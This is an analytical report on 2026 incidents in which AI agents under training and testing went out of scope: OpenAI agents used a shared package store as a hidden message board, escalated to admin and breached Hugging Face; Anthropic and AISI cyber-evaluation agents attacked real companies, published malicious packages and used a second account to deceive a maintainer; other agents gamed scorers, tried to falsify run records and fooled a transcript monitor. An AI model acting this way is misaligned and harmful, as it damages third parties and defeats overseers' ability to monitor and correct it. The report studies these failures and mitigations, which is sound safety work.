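### What the rising curve shows

OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs, including the models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the intrusion. Most of this cheating was the familiar kind, in which models find answers on public websites or in version history. One graph shows that the rate at which agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure also rose.

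The graph covers only part of one training run, for a model that OpenAI was investigating because of the intrusion. It doesn't show how often other models probe their machines, or whether the rise continued. In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level in one run, but serious cases increased sharply.

The curve is what one would expect if rewarding probing led to more of it, but it can't establish the cause by itself. During training, a model may also become more capable, work longer on each task or encounter a different mix of tasks. A second run that didn't reward probing would help separate these explanations.

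The finding also rests mainly on OpenAI's own account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July intrusion on OpenAI's premises, but their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training. They also did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

In another developer's audit, sessions that went out of bounds scored much higher than the rest. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training language models to work in teams. After its developers removed later commits from a set of coding tasks, 24 of the 66 sessions in the audit fetched the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the tasks, but training under a rule like the one above would strongly favour fetching.

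### DeepSeek's sandboxes

In their September 2026 account, Huang and colleagues distinguish two risks. Agents may obtain answers through unintended channels, so a task appears to pass when they haven't solved it. They may also damage the environment they run in, which can ruin their own task or other tasks on the same infrastructure.

Agents looking for leftover answers searched files, logs and communication channels that belonged to the platform, not the task. Some tried to send the platform forged requests, and some tried to overwrite a system program it used. Others searched outside the sandbox, scanning the network for servers that held copies of public code and installing newer versions of software packages, hoping these already contained the code they had to write.

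Damage often came from ordinary mistakes. One agent searched for text across its whole file system, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate machine as an exercise but ran the commands in its own container, with a similar result. A third started a command that prints output endlessly, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of it.

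In one case, after DeepSeek introduced controls on which files and channels agents could use, an agent searching for answers tried to reach the protected files by another route. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. Agents can explore an access control like any other part of the machine, and they may earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in it.

Before agents start a task, DeepSeek also removes material left over from building it, and it sets network permissions separately for each task. Huang and colleagues write that their access controls solve only part of the problem. They describe individual incidents, and their experiments measure the platform's performance, so it is unclear how common the behaviour is or how much the controls reduce it.

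### ROME and the cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an agent model built by research teams affiliated with Alibaba, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

The researchers learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration error or an outside attack, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs.

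The researchers compared the alert times with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection that could give someone at an outside computer remote access. The researchers also found that processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency.

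According to the paper, no prompt asked for this behaviour and no task required it. The researchers infer that it arose as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but they don't identify a goal that it served. In OpenAI's two cases, the breakouts produced the result that earned the reward, so it is clear why training would strengthen them. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't make a coding test pass, and the paper doesn't explain how it would have earned a reward.

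A reader commenting on *sfv's Shortform*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. A connection that lets someone in from outside is very useful to an intruder looking for computers to mine cryptocurrency on, but nearly useless to an agent that is already inside. The evidence in the paper fits this explanation too, because installing the package would have led to the traffic, and the alerts would still have coincided with the agent's tool use.

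It is also uncertain which model was involved. The researchers attribute the events to reinforcement learning but describe them in the part of the paper about preparing training data. At that stage they were using various language models to produce example runs, so the agent may not have been ROME.

The passage includes no extracts from the logs, which might settle these questions. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (Axios, March 2026) reported that neither the research team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment. Its headline is more confident than the evidence justifies. The case is weak evidence that training teaches agents to acquire resources, but it shows that a team can miss serious activity on its own training machines until a firewall flags it.

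The researchers responded by building tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding job that gives the agent an incentive to change protected system files. They paired these tasks with example runs that avoid the unsafe actions, for use in later training.

### Repairing the tasks

OpenAI found that probing was particularly common when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or broken. In May 2026, one of its agents had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but its sandbox had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent worked on it at length and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Wijk and colleagues similarly noticed that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat in the July tests usually had impossible tasks.

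The rule for calculating advantages helps explain why such tasks teach agents to probe. Honest work always scores zero on a blocked task, so training can reinforce only attempts that break out and pass. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them, but if one breaks out and passes, that attempt's advantage is 0.94. On a solvable task, honest solutions also earn rewards, so training can reinforce those too.

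Finding and fixing bad tasks takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* describes training with 147 environments, which the developers audited every one to three days. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They fixed broken or misgraded tasks in 34 of these, and leaks that revealed some form of the answer to the agents in 60. They also saw agents probe the platform in 25 environments. In one of these, a capture-the-flag exercise, agents did so in 23 of 146 sessions.

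Blocking one exploit may not be enough to stop agents from cheating. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The evaluator made small changes to the test programs to catch agents that had stored the expected outputs. One agent built a table of outputs that ignored those changes and scored 1,247, when the best honest score was 289. The developers concluded that the complete fix was to generate new test programs for every submission, so the agent would have no known answers to store.

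Before training began, Xiaomi used an agent to search the environments for leaks and exploits. The developers repaired what it found and repeated the process until it could no longer find any. During training, a grader set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of runs throughout the final training process, which excludes any cheating the grader missed. With about 25,000 runs per training step, 1 percent would be about 250 cases.

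Setting the reward to zero also doesn't always discourage cheating. If other attempts at the same task passed honestly, the cheating attempt counts as a failure and gets a negative advantage. But if the cheating attempt was the only one that passed, all 16 attempts have a reward of zero and an advantage of zero. On a blocked task, an agent that probes would then do no worse than one that gives up.

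A penalty for probing would change that. OpenAI is expanding its use of models that detect and discourage misaligned behaviour during training, and is setting thresholds for when staff should intervene in a training run. However, it notes that deciding what to penalise is difficult because people sometimes want agents to find shortcuts. Builders could also reward an agent for stopping and reporting that a task is blocked. But to reward only truthful reports, the evaluator would have to know which tasks are blocked, and builders who knew that could repair or remove those tasks.

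## Hacking tests in which agents reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each found that agents they were testing for hacking ability had attacked real organisations on the internet, often after making no progress against their assigned target. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a computer.

### Why the target matters

In a capture-the-flag test, the designers hide a string of characters, called the flag, where an ordinary user can't read it, such as on a protected server. The agent gets a starting point and a description of the target, and has to find a weakness that lets it reach the flag. A program then checks whether the string the agent submits matches the flag.

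This comparison doesn't show how the agent obtained the flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. Only 62 to 87 percent of the recovered flags, depending on the set of challenges, followed a demonstrated attack on the target. In other cases, the agent found the flag in the open, remembered it, or worked it out without demonstrating an attack. A simple filter for suspicious commands was useless because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a shortcut in another.

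A capture-the-flag test also makes the designed action set harder to define. In the gridworld, the designers could list four moves. Here they want the agent to guess passwords and read files it hasn't been given access to, so a list of permitted methods would exclude very little. The designed action set is better defined as a set of method-target pairs. Almost any method is acceptable as long as the target is in the *scope*, the systems that the agent has permission to attack. For example, guessing the password of the exercise machine is a designed action, but guessing a stranger's password is a breakout and may be a crime outside a test.

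Scope can also rule out particular methods. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks in which the agent can get the flag only by breaking a stated limit. In one, the agent has to check whether an ordinary user of a fictional helpdesk can read a restricted ticket. The prompt tells it to avoid changing who owns a ticket, but the only way to read this one is to reassign it. Any agent that submits the flag has therefore broken the limit. An agent that submits nothing may have broken it too, so a language model checks those transcripts for violations.

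Eight models broke the limits in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. Caldwell and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound because every task forces the agent to choose between reaching the goal and following the rule. More capable models did not necessarily break the limits more often. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when no scope was stated, but stayed within the limits far more often when one was.

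### A broken challenge in 2024

OpenAI described an early case in its 2024 system card for o1. One of the hacking challenges was broken, so o1 couldn't attack the intended target. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), o1 found a management interface left open by mistake on the machine hosting the test and used it to read protected files.

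Hacking was o1's job, but this was still a breakout because the host machine was not its target. By contrast, Marchand and colleagues built a test in which the agent's task is to escape a container. They put each container inside a virtual machine, which kept agents isolated after they got out. While developing the test, the researchers found four unplanned escape routes, some of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine.

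### Anthropic's search of its old runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. All six took place in test environments from Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. The prompts also put no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

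In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It had trouble with the intended target, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company after about 1,800 actions. It downloaded the company's user records, read private data and deleted an account.

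Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target through PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It published a malicious package, expecting the target company to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, exposed login details that Mythos 5 used to get into the security company's database. Earlier in the run, the model had needed a phone number to register an account, and had tried but failed to find money to pay for the number.

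The third was a research model that Anthropic used internally. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, partway through the run. While looking for a replacement, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but an error in the harness kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it thought was part of the exercise, and read one person's private information.

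### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

Anthropic then ran resampling experiments on the first three incidents. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, changed some of what it saw, and counted how often it still went ahead.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did when signs of reality appeared | What stopped it in reruns |
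|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Continued in all four runs | A clear statement that it had no permission |
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Considered that they might be real, then dismissed the idea | An unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, with other contestants' targets | Stopped after recognising a company | An assertion that the situation was real, or a way to end the task without penalty |
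| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Rarely considered that they might be unrelated | Not tested |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further evidence made almost no difference. It engaged the real website in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns, and in 67 percent when researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A more forceful note from the operator brought the rate to zero. The error that mattered was the model's assumption that it had permission. Its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 percent of reruns, though when researchers asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

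Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, its reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 percent of its actions. Stronger evidence near the decision to publish the package raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of reruns, about as often as before. A single line stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

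In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting. The reruns make this look more like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions of recognising the company only 5.5 percent of the time. But when the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

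### Six runs in 141,006

The figures from the July review give a base rate of

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.000043

or about 4 in 100,000 runs. This is the share of the examined runs in which Anthropic's search found that a model had gained unauthorised access to a real system. It leaves out failed attempts and anything the search missed. The six runs are also not six independent events, since four of them came from the same evaluation and involved the same company.

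The rate doesn't show how often a model would attack a real system if it had the chance. For that, one would have to separate three probabilities:

P(incident) = P(open route) × P(agent finds it, if open) × P(agent attacks, if it finds it)

Anthropic hasn't published how often the internet was open or how often the agent found a real system. If both happened in one run in 10,000, the base rate would mean that agents attacked in about 43 percent of those runs.

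The incident rate depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found only the same four incidents. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate is lower mostly because the search included so many transcripts in which an incident was very unlikely.

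To study the last probability, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag test with no solution inside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are probably too high, because the model running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the tested model also correctly believed that the situation was in some way fake.

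### Two incidents at the AI Security Institute

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an AISI hacking test that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. Like o1, the model turned to the systems running the test. It wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

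The more serious incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, when AISI was comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, with internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions |
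|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent found the project by searching for keywords and apparently mistook it for part of the task. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. It planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

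The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. The percentages in the table are therefore a rough guide to how often a fresh agent would do the same.

In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. That error can't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent's attempt to deceive the maintainer doesn't settle this, because it might also try to deceive a simulated one.

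### Faulty set-up or faulty model

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure here means that a model acts against its developers' wishes because of its own dispositions. Anthropic had a reasonable case, since a sealed network would have prevented all the incidents, the models had an explicit order to break into something, and the prompt contained false information about the internet. Hacking exercises also often include realistic details, so a real-looking target is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Willison takes a similar view of AISI's incident, calling it "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled filters.

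The Opus 4.7 runs fit this account least well. If the false statement about the internet had been the main cause, the attacks should have ended when the model realised that its target was real. It realised this in all four runs and continued each time. Anthropic said in July that the model had assumed the real company was part of the challenge. The reruns support that explanation, but they also show that the model didn't check its assumption.

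AISI's results are also evidence against a purely operational explanation. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so they were less likely to believe mistakenly that everything they reached was simulated. The set-up was much the same for all seven models, yet five did nothing out of scope.

Anthropic has since changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems, alongside the operational one. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It still holds that its four incidents did not show a new kind of misalignment, since the models pursued only their assigned tasks and didn't try to hide what they had done.

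The revised view seems right, because the open network explains how the agents could harm real companies but not why they chose to attack them.

An agent that attacks a stranger's computer while believing the computer is part of the exercise has still broken out. But the reason for the false belief affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agent is mistaken only because the prompt was misleading, accurate information should correct the mistake and the agent should stop. Opus 4.7 mostly behaved this way once it had information about permission. If the goal of finishing the task also influences what the agent believes is in scope, the agent may explain away evidence that a system is out of scope. Mythos 5 often seems to have done this.

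That kind of reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but one training decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its staff found more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where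 10 is worst.

Nearly all of this evidence about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR's publications list included no report on the incidents as of 5 November 2026. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress pressed Anthropic to release METR's findings in full. They also objected that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident, which was not yet known when they wrote, went undetected for about seven months.

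Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, and to write limits as instructions instead of descriptions. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, and an agent that believes it may conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated. "You should not access the internet" still applies in that case, though it may have less effect later in a long run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so the new rules also require a monitor that is given the scope and can stop a run in progress.

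## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together while taking a hacking test. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. In the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, by contrast, agents mostly acted alone, although a few at AISI reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

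### Isolated agents and a shared store

The test was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must produce a working attack that uses the flaw. The agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a flag from the separate container where the program runs. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, the instructions told the agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

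ExploitGym was designed to allow an unusually narrow set of actions for a hacking test, because it fixes the method as well as the target. An agent could run commands in its own container, install software packages, and attack one program through one flaw. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and meant each to work without contact with the others or the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

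Agents without internet access still need software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package store using a product called Artifactory. If an agent requested a package that the store didn't have, the store could fetch it from outside and keep a copy. All the agents therefore had access to a shared service that could contact the outside world.

### How the store became a message board and a way out

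Two agents can communicate through any system that one of them can change and the other can read. The designers thought of the package store as a list of packages, s. The store's full state, x, also included any files and folders that its users had created.

Agents discovered this during training. On 8 May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task accidentally left a file in the store while trying to reach the internet through it. Four days later, an agent in another run could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. Leaving notes required no security flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that could write to the store.

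The agents' way out depended on the store's outside connection, which it needed to request packages from other computers. By 26 May, partly using information from the message board, agents had found a flaw that let them choose where some of those requests went. OpenAI's technical report describes the later steps, which used several other kinds of weakness.

| Date (2026) | What the agents achieved | Kind of weakness |
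|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for one another | A shared login with permission to write |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | A server that sent requests for its users without enough checks |
| 26 June | Became administrators of the store | A faulty check when renewing a login |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Folder names that any agent could create and read |
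| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again | A previously unknown flaw in the store |
| 10 July | Obtained working logins for Hugging Face accounts | Login details exposed in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Unsafe processing of datasets that users upload |
| 11–12 July | Gained administrator-level access to groups of servers | Powerful login details within reach of a compromised server |

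OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic overloaded the store on 4 July. Responders found an administrator account that agents had created, took the store offline and rebuilt it. They removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were using the store to communicate, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

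The rebuilding erased the old notes, but agents could still create folders in the new store, and the store could still contact the outside world. On 8 July, the agents began using folder names to write messages. OpenAI says the research model behind most of this activity was trained while the earlier board existed, and thinks that training probably made the idea come more easily. But the agent that started the main July board did not know of any other board. Wijk and colleagues found that it had spent hours testing what the store allowed, concluded that its task was impossible, and noticed other agents' activity before it wrote, "Could communicate via cache names!" It may have reached the idea by reasoning alone, though a transcript can't show what training contributed.

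The agents were first able to run commands at Hugging Face on a single worker, a program that processes datasets. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 workers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. It didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, after agents had also broken into OpenAI's infrastructure and set off another alert. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed what it then called a "security incident during model evaluation".

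### Who took part

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

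If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them ended up on the board. But over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began joined the attack.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They could not run the research model or access OpenAI's data directly, and relied on transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI had selected most of these by searching for use of the message board, so the investigators could learn little from them about why most agents never found it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing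 important to their conclusions, except where noted.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change an innocent-looking label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. These problems affect conclusions about what agents wanted more than the number of messages, which the investigators could check against the copy of the board.

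### What agents could do together

The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget. During its active periods, this successor issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents also developed rules for using shared resources, including calls to hold or veto an action, but these didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

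Communication also let agents carry out experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone. A run normally ends when the agent submits its answer, so the agent can't use anything it learns from being scored. The board let agents leave behind programs that would report to the others after their own runs had ended. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Some agents recruited others that were running low on budget to try experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent approved such an experiment only if the volunteer would "accept permadeath".

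OpenAI had trained models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit generalised to improvised channels, which would explain these sacrifices more simply than loyalty would. Only 21 of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack at its peak gave helping others as a reason.

Sharing discoveries can make a large difference even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone will make all three with a probability of one in a billion. Even among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about one in a million. If the agents share what they find, the group needs just one agent to make each discovery. The chance that this happens for a given discovery is

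1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,200 ≈ 0.70

and the chance that it happens for all three is about 0.70³, or 34 percent.

The real agents were mostly copies of one model and may have got stuck in the same places, so this example probably exaggerates the advantage. But the attack did spread in a similar way. One agent found Hugging Face logins and later a way to read files from the company's servers. Another reproduced the file-reading method and posted it, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. A third then ran commands on the servers.

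Agents could also use what earlier agents had discovered. On 19 July, agents from a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store and used them to regain administrator access.

It is harder to say how much collaboration helped the agents reach their original goal. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But they did not see the agents develop a general way of fooling the scorer in the period they studied, and some of the collaboration may have been a distraction.

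### How the agents reasoned about going out of scope

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew they were acting outside their task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The scan for this kind of awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, too few to show how common it was. It found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

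At least some of OpenAI's agents understood the limits and ignored them, whereas in the incidents at Anthropic, Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission and Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real. The attack also meets both tests for a breakout raised in the discussion of coding agents, because it fell outside what the designers intended and required agents to disregard an instruction and get past barriers.

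Some agents held back, but the investigators found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another had the access to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, although it continued with the intrusion. A third asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

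No agent is known to have tried to alert a human, and a scan of all the transcripts turned up only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section on "difficult tasks without a safe exit", which suggests that OpenAI also sees the lack of an acceptable way to stop as part of the problem.

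### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions and other material related to their tests. Wijk and colleagues instead conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The second explanation makes more sense given what the agents already had. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They didn't submit these flags because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would examine each transcript and reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it through the specified flaw. They therefore looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer, and some of them tried to falsify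 the records of their own runs. They hoped that material at Hugging Face, such as records of other ExploitGym runs, would give them clues.

The agents were wrong about the scoring. According to the investigators, OpenAI had not set up a check of how an agent obtained its flag, so the agents could have cheated their way to a perfect score without attacking Hugging Face, by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

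To compare motives, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
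| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI classifier judged that around 60 percent of these agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30 percent in solutions or records of other runs. The investigators did not check the classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, a record of another agent's run might contain a solution, a clue about the scorer, or both. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

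OpenAI's explanation may fit the earlier stages better. On 8 July, agents were already asking one another for public material on Hugging Face about OpenAI's tests. The search for logins began when an agent found a restricted dataset there containing records of runs from a similar test. But by the time hundreds of agents joined the attack, most of them seem to have focused more on the scorer than on answers.

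The difference affects what might have prevented the attack. Removing every solution from Hugging Face would not have removed the main motive. The agents believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts, but this didn't deter them from cheating, and it gave them a reason to look for ways around the supposed check. Such checks may not have this effect in general, because many of these agents had tasks with no honest solution. Agents with solvable tasks might have responded to the same belief by doing the work properly.

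### Whether it was an outlier

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it names are impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. It adds that the agents ran without its product safeguards, which it says would have flagged many of their dangerous actions.

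In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. He objects that OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board on several occasions and chose not to stop the work or tell their superiors. He argues that the warning signs increased during training and were "not that hidden", and he warns against confusing measures that suppress the symptoms of misalignment with measures that reduce it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already argued that attempts to play the event down missed the point, which was that a misaligned AI had gone rogue. But the essay acknowledges that one could see the event as a natural result of two familiar trends, AI systems' cheating on tests and their growing skill at hacking.

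The July attack was unusually severe, but several parts of it had happened before. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents left messages in May, reached the internet later that month and took over the package store in June. Some of this happened during ordinary training tasks rather than hacking tests. An event that depends on several conditions is also less surprising when a company runs millions of agents and the conditions tend to occur together. For instance, a persistent agent with an impossible task has more time to find other agents with the same problem.

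OpenAI has since changed how it runs and monitors its agents. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused some aspects of training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now monitors its agents' written reasoning and use of tools much more closely. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and staff who received earlier alerts didn't stop the runs.

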